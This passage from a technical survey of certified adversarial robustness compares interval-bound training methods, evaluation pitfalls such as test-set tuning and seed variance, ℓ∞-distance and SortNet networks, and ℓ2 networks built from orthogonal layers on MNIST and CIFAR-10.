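Tuning seems to matter more than the batch normalisation faults. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the *CTBENCH* code, and new settings gave 93.80%. *CTBENCH* cautions that the two effects can't be separated cleanly, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not. The choice of code and settings mattered far more for IBP on a smaller, five-layer network, where it certified 92.88% with *CTBENCH* and 81.81% with De Palma and colleagues' implementation. The difference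 for MTL-IBP was only one point.

*CTBENCH* still reports only one point on each method's trade-off between clean and certified accuracy, chosen for certified accuracy. At 2/255, five of the six methods lost clean accuracy when retuned, and CROWN-IBP lost almost four percentage points. Part of their gain in certified accuracy may therefore have come from giving up clean accuracy.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

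The 2026 study *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* compares the methods over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. Along this front, networks with higher clean accuracy have lower certified accuracy.

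The researchers searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with three runs of 100 trials per method and benchmark. After each trial, a statistical model predicted both accuracies for untried settings, and the search picked the settings expected to extend the front most. These settings included the learning rate, the optimiser, the training radius, the length of the ramp-up and the weight of each loss term. Incomplete verifiers scored the trials, and α,β-CROWN then certified selected networks from each front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

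The table gives the two ends of each CIFAR-10 front, again with clean accuracy first.

| Method | 2/255, highest clean | 2/255, highest certified | 8/255, highest clean | 8/255, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
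| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

Across the four methods, the Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR is better where clean accuracy matters most, and MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy. One SABR network, with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, beats the originally published results of both methods on both measures.

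At 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the joint front. The two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, contribute those with high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP contribute those with high certified accuracy. *CTBENCH* reported that MTL-IBP led IBP by almost six points of clean accuracy at nearly equal certified accuracy. When the new search tuned both methods, that lead fell to 1.6 points, with an IBP network reaching 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy and a comparable MTL-IBP network reaching 54.18% and 35.27%.

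The largest correction was to CROWN-IBP at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from the published 53.97% to 60.94% and clean accuracy rose by almost five points. The best network there kept the tight linear bound to the end of training, whereas the best settings at 8/255 replaced it almost entirely with interval bounds. The search also restored the gradual shift from clean loss to certified loss, which Shi and colleagues had dropped in 2021. The study found this shift crucial for both older methods.

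SABR and MTL-IBP may still have room to improve at 2/255, because the search relied on incomplete verifiers. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks certified at 2/255, the rank correlation between incomplete and complete verification scores was only 0.33, compared with 0.98 at 8/255. The search at 2/255 could therefore easily have missed a network that would have scored higher under branch and bound.

The study's researchers handled batch normalisation for SABR and MTL-IBP as De Palma and colleagues did, and they doubt that this choice makes a decisive difference. Their results at 2/255 support this view, since they match or beat those of *CTBENCH* without using its corrections.

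### Tuning on the test set

Researchers normally choose settings on held-out training images and use the test images only once, at the end, but in certified training they usually choose settings by test accuracy. De Palma and colleagues say they did this to keep their comparison with earlier work fair, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* does it in its main experiments for the same reason.

Choosing the best of many settings by their test-set scores inflates the reported results. The standard error on the test set is about half a point, so if 100 networks were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about 1.2 points better than it really was. The real inflation should be smaller because networks tend to fail on the same images, but it grows with the number of settings tried. A new method therefore gets an unfair advantage if it is tuned more than the methods it is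 compared with.

To measure the effect, the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 search, choosing the settings on a held-out random fifth of the training images and then evaluating the chosen networks on the test set. The new fronts were strictly worse than the old ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. The study concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise. The certificates remain valid. Some of the loss may come from training on only 40,000 images, since a fifth were held out. Retraining with the chosen settings on all 50,000 would separate the two effects.

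### The cost of verification

Fair comparisons are rare partly because they take so much computation. At 2/255, certifying the ten MTL-IBP networks took 1,311 hours, while the whole search that produced them took 237. SABR took 1,585 hours to certify. Each job ran on one H100, a high-end data-centre graphics card. At 8/255, certification took only 391 hours for MTL-IBP and 518 for SABR, because incomplete verifiers settle most of the images.

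A few difficult images take up much of this time. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the totals at 2/255 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR. The study describes this as a more than tenfold saving, but its figures show a six- to sevenfold one. Certified accuracy fell slightly, but runs with the shorter limit still identified most of the networks on the front. Reducing the number of training trials did more harm than shortening the time limit.

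A long time limit is therefore useful mainly for the final figure, where it gives groups with more computing power a small advantage. The researchers argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep extending the limit to verify a few more images.

### Variation between random seeds

Training begins from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026) argue in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* that this variation is large enough to cast doubt on most claimed improvements.

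Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, it certified an average of 54.3% of the images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The standard deviation in clean accuracy was only 0.057 points. On a second task, detecting frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation in certified accuracy reached 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these figures with the gains reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, including Müller and colleagues' SABR paper. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals.

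The comparison is misleading because the ten networks had ordinary training, whereas most of the eleven papers study networks trained or designed to be certifiable. Ordinary training does nothing to make robustness provable, so a network's certified accuracy depends largely on chance. The MNIST radii were also at least twelve times smaller than the usual 0.1, in a range where certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At that rate, a standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the radius a network can withstand, or a quarter of a grey level.

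The spread is far smaller with certified training. *CTBENCH* ran each method with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.21 points on MNIST and 0.09 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* found a spread of at most about 0.5 points and treats smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. This variation is too small to explain gains of several points, but many published gains are smaller than one point.

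Reporting the best of three runs also inflates results. On average, the best run is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 0.3 points at the typical CIFAR-10 spread, which is as large as the whole range between the five leading methods at 8/255 in *CTBENCH*. Choosing settings on a single seed has a similar effect. In *CTBENCH*, nine of the twelve headline CIFAR-10 figures are higher than the mean over three seeds. For example, IBP's headline figure at 2/255 is 55.99%, but it averages 55.32% over the three seeds.

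*CTBENCH* states that most of its improvements over published results exceed three standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, this is true of four of the six methods at 2/255 and none at 8/255. At 8/255, four of its means are below the published figures.

Le and Cao also tested whether seeds that do well on some images do well on others. They split the 100 images in half and compared the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.966 on MNIST but fell to 0.311 at one radius on the Mars images. So picking the best seed on MNIST does yield a better network, but this isn't evidence that the training method is better.

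### Which gains survive

The clearest real gain is at a perturbation radius of 2/255, where combining attacks with interval bounds improved both standard and certified accuracy. The best SABR and MTL-IBP networks certify about 8.5 points more than the best IBP network, which is many times the variation between seeds. They certify about 3.6 points more than a well-tuned CROWN-IBP network, still well outside that variation. The published lead over CROWN-IBP was about nine points, and more than half of it came from weak tuning and weaker verification of the older method.

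There is little evidence of progress among the combined methods. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00% and SABR 63.62% over three seeds at 2/255, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the tuned fronts, their best certified accuracies differ by 0.12 points. De Palma and colleagues had already found that SABR performed about as well as their own losses once they tuned it carefully.

The evidence for the 2026 methods that learn from an attack-trained teacher is weaker than their published comparisons suggest. At 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point above that of the best tuned MTL-IBP network. CC-Dist's published result is within half a point of the tuned SABR network on both clean and certified accuracy. The six-run experiments with CC-Dist show that a teacher improves CC-IBP, but no one has tuned the teacher-based methods and the older methods with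 the same extensive search.

On MNIST at 0.3, the new search brought plain IBP to 94.00%, level with AD-CERT's 93.98%. The study suggests that interval-based training has reached its limit on that benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the claimed gains in certified accuracy since 2021 are too small to distinguish from the effects of tuning and random seeds, and most of the apparent gain in clean accuracy disappears when IBP is tuned equally well. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39% is much harder to attribute to tuning or random seeds, because it is more than four points above every ReLU network in either study, a gap several times larger than any variation between seeds reported at this radius.

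## Why do networks built on ℓ∞ distances lead at 8/255?

The best ReLU networks certify about 36% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Networks built from a different kind of neuron passed 40% in 2021 and now hold the deterministic record of 41.78%. Bohang Zhang and colleagues at Peking University developed them in three papers. (This group is not the one behind CROWN-IBP, whose first author is also called Zhang.)

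### A neuron that measures distance

An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a ReLU. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced it with

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input and its weight, plus a bias b. It needs no ReLU because taking the largest difference is already non-linear.

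If the input changes from x to x′, the triangle inequality gives

‖x′ − w‖∞ ≤ ‖x − w‖∞ + ‖x′ − x‖∞,

and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. The output therefore never changes by more than the largest change in any one input, which makes the neuron 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞. Since every neuron in a layer obeys this limit, so does the layer, and so does any stack of layers. Euclidean distances would not work in the same way. Each neuron would still change by at most the length of the input change, but many neurons could change at once, and the combined length of their changes could be much greater.

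A perturbation of size ε can lower the winning score by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε, so it can shrink the margin by at most 2ε. The prediction is therefore certified at any radius below half the margin. In the general rule given by Brau and colleagues, a network with Lipschitz constant L under an ℓp norm has a certified radius equal to the margin divided by L · 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The divisor is 2L for ℓ∞, where q is 1, and √2 · L for ℓ2, where q is 2.

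An ℓ∞-distance neuron with weights (0.1, 0.9) and no bias outputs the larger of the gaps between its inputs and weights. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the gaps are 0.4 and 0.7, so the output is 0.7. If each input can move by up to 0.1, the first gap never exceeds 0.5 and the second ranges from 0.6 to 0.8, so the output stays between 0.6 and 0.8. In the earlier interval example, the same change of 0.1 moved the output of an ordinary neuron with weights 2 and −3 by up to 0.5.

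This neuron can represent class A, and a second neuron, with weights (0.6, 0.4), can represent class B. The second neuron outputs 0.2. The network uses negative distances as scores, so B wins by −0.2 − (−0.7) = 0.5, and the certified radius is 0.25. The true radius is slightly larger, at 0.3, because moving the input closer to A's weights does not at first move it further from B's.

Certification needs only the scores the network already computes. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set takes a few seconds on one graphics card, compared with about ten hours for AD-CERT's ReLU network at 8/255.

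### Why the first networks trained badly

The largest gap depends on only one input, so the gradient is zero for all the others. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained such a network directly, less than 1% of its parameters changed in a pass through the data. They therefore began training with the ℓp distance, (Σ|xᵢ − wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), which depends on every input and approaches the largest gap as p grows. They raised p gradually from 8 to 1,000 and finished with the exact ℓ∞ distance. In the two-input example, p = 8 gives a distance of 0.701 instead of 0.7, and the first input has a gradient of about 0.02 instead of zero.

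The resulting network reached 33.30% certified accuracy at 8/255. The paper's main figure, 35.42%, came from a hybrid in which a small ordinary network takes the distance network's outputs as its inputs. An attacker who changes each pixel by at most ε can change each of these outputs by at most ε, so interval arithmetic can then bound the small network's outputs and complete the certification.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) showed that these networks had enough capacity to be robust on their training images. Suppose any two training images of different classes are more than 2r apart in ℓ∞. The first layer can have one neuron per training image, with that image as its weights. The second layer can then output, for each class, minus the distance to the nearest image of that class. At a training image, its own class scores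 0 and every other class scores below −2r, which certifies a radius of r. The paper gives r = 0.106 for CIFAR-10, more than three times 8/255. Such a network only memorises its training set, so the construction is weak evidence of test accuracy, but it does show that training was failing to find good solutions.

They traced the failure to a conflict between the ℓp distances and the loss. The 2021 training used the hinge loss, max(θ − margin, 0), which is zero once an image's margin exceeds θ. The natural choice for θ is just over 2ε, or 16/255, but the original settings used 80/255. Smaller values gave worse results because a layer of ℓp neurons with d inputs can amplify an ℓ∞ change by a factor of d^(1/p). Over the six layers of the CIFAR-10 network, with p = 8, these factors multiply to 568. A margin of 16/255 therefore guaranteed almost nothing early in training, and margins collapsed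 as p rose. With θ at 80/255, only 1.62% of training images finished above the threshold. For the rest, the loss was linear in the margin, so training raised the average margin regardless of ε.

The improved loss is

λ · (cross-entropy) + min(max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1),

where λ decays towards zero as p rises. Cross-entropy has no threshold, so it keeps enlarging margins while the Lipschitz constant is still high. The second term takes over later. It is flat for misclassified images, so training concentrates on the images it can still make certifiable. With the same architecture, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, the median of eight runs.

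### What weighted sums cannot represent

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks built from ordinary neurons did poorly under ℓ∞, even on MNIST. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains why using Boolean functions, which take only zeros and ones as inputs. For a layer of weighted sums to be 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, the absolute values of each neuron's weights must add up to at most 1. A network of such layers, with 1-Lipschitz activations between them, cannot robustly compute even a logical OR.

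Suppose a network must tell whether an image of d pixels contains any white pixel. It must then separate the all-black image from each of the d images with exactly one white pixel. Turning one pixel white changes a first-layer neuron by at most the size of its weight on that pixel. Because each neuron's absolute weights add up to at most 1, its changes over all d images also add up to at most 1. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of such changes, so its own changes total at most 1 too, and the same is true at every depth.

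Each of the two class scores therefore changes by at most 1 in total over the d images, so for at least one image the gap between them changes by at most 2/d. That change has to turn a lead for "no white pixel" into a lead for "some white pixel", so one of the two margins is at most 1/d and its certified radius is at most 1/(2d). With 784 pixels, as in MNIST, this limit is about 0.0006, although a nearest-neighbour classifier achieves a radius of 0.5 on the same images. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit for every non-constant Boolean function that ignores the order of its inputs, whatever the network's size or activation function.

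Order statistics avoid the problem because the k-th largest of a set of numbers involves no averaging and never changes by more than the largest change in any of them. On zeros and ones, the maximum is OR and the minimum is AND. An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs its largest input if its weights and bias all equal −c, for a large enough c. Two layers of such neurons can represent any Boolean function and any order statistic.

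MaxMin networks, an earlier design that sorts neurons in pairs, need more than ten layers to approximate order statistics of 784 inputs. Earlier work used at most four layers, and such a network certified only 2.0% of MNIST images at a radius of 0.3.

This argument explains why distance networks beat other 1-Lipschitz networks under ℓ∞, but not why they beat ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. The theorem does not apply to those networks because their weights can be large.

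### SortNet: sorting through dropout

If order statistics matter, a neuron might do better using all of them than using the maximum alone. In SortNet, the 2022 paper's network, each neuron adds its own bias to every input, applies an activation such as the absolute value, and sorts the results from largest to smallest. It then takes a weighted sum of them, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest value gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron.

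Sorting thousands of values separately for every neuron would make training very slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid this sorting by fixing the weights at (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. The weighted sum then equals the average result of dropping each value at random with probability ρ and taking the largest remaining value.

With gaps of 0.7 and 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, and the weighted sum is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. If each gap is instead dropped at random with probability 0.5, the largest remaining gap is 0.7 half the time and 0.4 a quarter of the time. Both are dropped in the remaining quarter, which counts as 0, so the average is also 0.45. Training can therefore use dropout and a maximum instead of a sort. The finished network uses the exact sum, so its certificate is deterministic.

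The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, with AD-CERT's ReLU network for comparison.

| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance network | 98.66 / 97.73 | 98.54 / 92.64 | 60.33 / 50.94 | 56.80 / 33.30 |
| The same with an ordinary network on top | 98.86 / 97.60 | 98.56 / 93.09 | 65.62 / 51.05 | 50.80 / 35.42 |
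| ℓ∞-distance network, improved loss | 98.93 / 97.95 | 98.56 / 93.20 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 |
| SortNet | 99.01 / 98.14 | 98.46 / 93.40 | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
| SortNet with an ordinary network on top | – | – | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.13 / 39.99 |
| SortNet with generated data | – | – | – | 54.75 / 41.78 |
| AD-CERT (ReLU) | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 |

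At 8/255, most of the progress came from the new loss. SortNet improved on the 40.06% by only 33 test images, and the real difference may be smaller because its figure does not appear to be a median. SortNet gained more at 2/255, about two and a half points.

### The record of 41.78%

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, set the current record by training SortNet on a mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images. The diffusion model that produced the generated images was trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Certified accuracy was 41.78% with ten million generated images and 41.76% with one million, a difference of two test images. The six runs that used generated data without dropout all reached between 41.41% and 41.78%, so the result does not depend on one unusually good run.

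Without generated data, their best SortNet reached 39.72%, a little below its published figure, but their ℓ∞-distance network reached only 34.25%, almost six points below its own. The gain of about three points that they report for that network is therefore weak evidence of how much generated data would improve a well-trained one.

The record network has a dropout rate of zero, which puts all the weight on the largest value. According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, this makes SortNet with absolute values an ℓ∞-distance network. When training used only real images, dropout raised the best certified accuracy from 37.44% to 39.72%. With generated data, the best network with dropout reached 41.32%, slightly less than the best without it. Sorting therefore seems to have helped at this radius mainly by reducing overfitting, and much less through the extra functions that SortNet can represent.

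ReLU networks may not catch up by using the same generated data. In initial tests reported in the conference version, *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, adding this data made the results of De Palma and colleagues' bound-based method much worse.

No deterministic result above 41.78% appears to have been published since. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves 8/255 out of its comparison of recent gains because Lipschitz-based methods clearly lead there. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also from 2026, still ranks SortNet first at this radius, with the older figure of 40.39%.

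### Why the ranking reverses at 2/255

At 2/255, SortNet's best certified accuracy is eight points below AD-CERT's. It is also lower than the 60.5% that COLT had already certified by 2022, though COLT's verification was far slower.

At 2/255, SortNet trails AD-CERT because the network itself is weaker, not because its certificate is loose. A PGD attack left the plain SortNet with 57.03% accuracy, only 0.36 points above its certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier would add almost nothing. Its clean accuracy, at 66% to 68%, is barely above AD-CERT's certified accuracy.

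Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network benefits little from the Lipschitz property at a very small radius, while its problems with optimisation and generalisation remain. A 1-Lipschitz network has to change slowly everywhere, whatever radius it is meant to withstand, whereas a ReLU network certified at 2/255 only has to keep its answer within two grey levels of each image and can change sharply beyond that. SortNet's layers are also fully connected, so it lacks the convolutions that help ordinary networks recognise a pattern wherever it appears. Nobody has separated the effects of these two limitations by experiment, and Zhang and colleagues list convolutional versions as future work.

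AD-CERT's ReLU network loses its advantage at 8/255. Between the two radii, its clean accuracy falls by more than 25 points and SortNet's by only 11 to 14, which leaves the two with about the same clean accuracy. SortNet has the higher certified accuracy because more of its correct predictions are robust. Its certified record almost matches the 41.99% that AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher scores under attack. The teacher's true robust accuracy can therefore be at most 0.21 points higher than SortNet's, although its clean accuracy is almost 19 points higher.

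The Lipschitz constraint also has to suit the norm that bounds the attack. One network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ2. Its accuracy is 81.6% on clean images but only 21.0% under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

A large radius alone does not favour distance networks, however. On MNIST at 0.3, nearly ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius, SortNet certifies 93.40% and AD-CERT 93.98%. ReLU networks can be made certifiable there with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Distance networks lead on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where ReLU networks lose the most accuracy when made certifiable.

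## What do networks with bounded ℓ2 sensitivity achieve?

Weighted sums work poorly in 1-Lipschitz networks under ℓ∞ but well under ℓ2, because a matrix can rotate or reflect its input without changing Euclidean lengths. Over the past five years, the certified accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers built from such matrices has risen from 61.4% to 73.2% at the smallest commonly used ℓ2 radius, 36/255, or to 81.7% with generated training images. Certifying an image takes one pass through the network, as with distance networks.

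### From margin to radius

When an attacker changes an image by a perturbation of length r, the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network, taken together as one vector, also move by at most r. The margin shrinks by the fall in the winning score, a, plus the rise in the rival's score, b. Since a² + b² can't exceed r², the sum a + b is largest when both equal r/√2, which makes it √2 · r. The prediction therefore cannot change while √2 · r is below the margin, so

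certified radius = margin / √2.

For a network with Lipschitz constant L, the divisor is √2 · L.

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives "cat" a score of 0.9, "dog" 0.4 and every other class less. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.354, or about 90/255. The image counts as certified at 36/255 and 72/255 but not at 108/255, which requires a margin of about 0.6.

### Why multiplying layer constants fails

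The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it stretches any input. ReLU never stretches its input, so the product of the linear layers' constants is a valid bound for the whole network. In an ordinary network this bound is far too large. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, the pair leaves every input unchanged. Its true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4. With ten such pairs the product is over a million, and a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000007.

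Prach and Lampert (2022) explain in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* that each layer's Lipschitz constant describes a single direction of greatest stretch, and these directions usually don't line up from one layer to the next. Computing the exact constant of the whole network is NP-hard. Dividing each layer's weights by its constant after training makes the network 1-Lipschitz but shrinks the scores so much that the margins certify almost nothing. Imposing the limit during training works better, but a layer that preserves length in one direction may still shrink it in all the others, which weakens the signal in the forward pass and the gradient in the backward pass.

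An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, avoids both problems. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every input. The product of the Lipschitz constants for a stack of orthogonal layers is therefore 1, and the layers don't shrink gradients during backpropagation.

Brau and colleagues plot the difference around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certified the same image to a radius of 0.24.

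### Why these networks replace ReLU

A network made only of orthogonal linear layers could only rotate and reflect the image, so it also needs nonlinear activations. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it sets negative values to zero and blocks their gradients. Most ℓ2 networks instead use MaxMin, which preserves length and passes every gradient on because it only sorts neurons in pairs.

The absolute value has the same property. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) apply it to only a fixed share, β, of the channels. They show that MaxMin is a special case of this. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 2.83), and removing the minus sign and rotating back gives (3, 1), the original pair in descending order. In their tests on CIFAR-10, MaxMin and three values of β gave certified accuracies within one point of each other at every radius, and β = 0.75 was the best.

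### Penalising the bound: GloRo and LiResNet

GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, builds the product bound into the loss and does not constrain the weights. It estimates each layer's largest singular value by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ in turn to bring it towards the direction that W stretches most. The product of these estimates is a constant K for the network. GloRo then adds an eleventh class, meaning "not certified", whose score is the highest rival's score plus √2 · K · ε. The correct class outscores the eleventh only when the margin exceeds √2 · K · ε, which is the condition for a certificate. Training with ordinary cross-entropy loss on all eleven classes therefore both lowers K and raises the margins.

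Deep networks were difficult for this approach. A residual block outputs x + g(x), and the simplest bound on its constant is 1 plus the constant of g. LiResNet, from 2023, uses blocks with one convolution and no activation inside, x + Wx, so the program can bound the combined matrix I + W directly. If W halves its input and reverses its sign, the simple bound is 1.5, but the direct bound is 0.5, which is exact. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, note that even LiResNet gains little from more than about a dozen blocks. They suggest that any slack in the bounds compounds with depth.

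### Building orthogonal layers

The alternative is to compute W from unconstrained parameters by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. Two of these formulas start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, one that changes sign when transposed. Any square matrix V gives such a matrix, A = V − Vᵀ. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter used in 2021, is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), which Singla and Feizi published the same year, uses the matrix exponential:

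W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

For a 2 × 2 matrix A whose off-diagonal entries are a and −a, the Cayley transform gives a rotation by 2 arctan(a) radians, and the exponential gives a rotation by a radians.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal kernel does not make an orthogonal convolution when neighbouring windows overlap. Trockman and Kolter's method takes a Fourier transform of the image, which turns a convolution that wraps around the edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and then applies the Cayley transform to each matrix. This requires a matrix inversion per frequency and a Fourier transform in each direction. SOC avoids the Fourier transform by applying the series directly, one convolution per term. According to *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023), this takes 6 to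 12 convolutions per layer in both training and prediction. Cutting the series short leaves W only approximately orthogonal.

### Almost-orthogonal layers and SLL

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) give up exact orthogonality for a formula that takes little computation. Start with any matrix P and multiply its i-th column by

dᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

To see that the result never stretches a vector v, let wᵢ = dᵢvᵢ and M = PᵀP. The squared length of the output is the sum of Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ over all i and j. Since 2|wᵢwⱼ| is at most wᵢ² + wⱼ², this sum is at most Σᵢ(Σⱼ|Mᵢⱼ|)wᵢ², which equals Σᵢvᵢ², the squared length of v.

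If P has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), then PᵀP has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so the formula divides both columns by √1.6. The rescaled matrix preserves length in one direction and halves it in the perpendicular one. If the columns were at right angles, it would preserve length in both. Training favours matrices that preserve length, because larger outputs allow larger margins, so the columns move towards right angles without an explicit constraint. For convolutions, the amount of computation needed to find the factors depends on kernel size, not image size. At prediction time the factors are already part of the weights.

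Araujo and colleagues showed that many of these designs follow from a single condition. If T is a diagonal matrix and T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, then two layers are 1-Lipschitz:

g(x) = WT^(−1/2)x + b,  h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

Setting every diagonal entry of T to the squared largest singular value of W makes g a layer divided by its own Lipschitz constant. If WᵀW = I, setting T to I gives an orthogonal layer. Summing absolute values as above gives AOL. In the second form, setting the diagonal entries to the squared largest singular value gives the convex potential layer (CPL) of *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). SLL, the layer Araujo and colleagues proposed, also uses the second form, but multiplies the terms of the AOL sum by trainable ratios qⱼ/qᵢ.

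When W is a single unit vector w and T is 1, a layer of the second form leaves x unchanged where the ReLU is off and reflects x in the plane w·x + b = 0 where it is on. The layer therefore folds space along this plane, which never moves two points further apart. ReLU is less harmful inside such a layer because the gradient can still pass through the x term.

### Block reflectors

BRONet, a network by Lai and colleagues, uses reflections without the fold. Its layer, described in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, is

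W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. W reverses every direction in the space that the columns of V span and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. With the single column (1, 1), for example, it sends (x, y) to (−y, −x). A square V of full rank would reverse everything and give −I whatever its entries, so V has to be narrower than it is tall.

This formula is exact, needs no iteration, and requires inverting a smaller matrix than the Cayley transform does. For convolutions, BRONet applies it at each frequency after a Fourier transform. A single layer can produce only symmetric orthogonal matrices, so it cannot represent most rotations. A stack of layers can combine reflections into rotations.

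### LipNeXt: staying orthogonal during training

All these formulas are part of the network, so every training step has to compute them and pass gradients through them. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X directly and changes only the update rule. An ordinary gradient step would destroy orthogonality, so LipNeXt keeps only the part of the gradient that is tangent to the surface of orthogonal matrices, turns it into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and replaces X with X · exp(Δ). The new matrix is orthogonal because exp(Δ) is orthogonal, and so is any product of orthogonal matrices.

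SOC also uses an exponential, but of the whole weight matrix, which can be far from zero, so the series needs many terms. LipNeXt exponentiates only one training step, Δ, which is small because the learning rate is about 0.001. When the size of Δ is below 0.05, the program stops at I + Δ + Δ²/2, with an error of at most about 0.00002. It adds terms for larger steps and computes the full exponential when the size reaches 1. The errors accumulate, so once per pass through the training data the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 72/255 fell from 58.8% to 57.2%.

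LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign, so LipNeXt performs the shift directly. Each block rotates the channels with one orthogonal matrix, shifts a sixteenth of them by one pixel in each of the four directions, and rotates back. A second orthogonal matrix and the activation follow. Without shifts, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer compare neighbouring pixels. Accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when all the channels were shifted, perhaps because no channel then kept the original positions.

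### Training for large margins

Bounded sensitivity alone certifies very little. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) reports results for one 1-Lipschitz architecture trained with different settings of the loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while another gave 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

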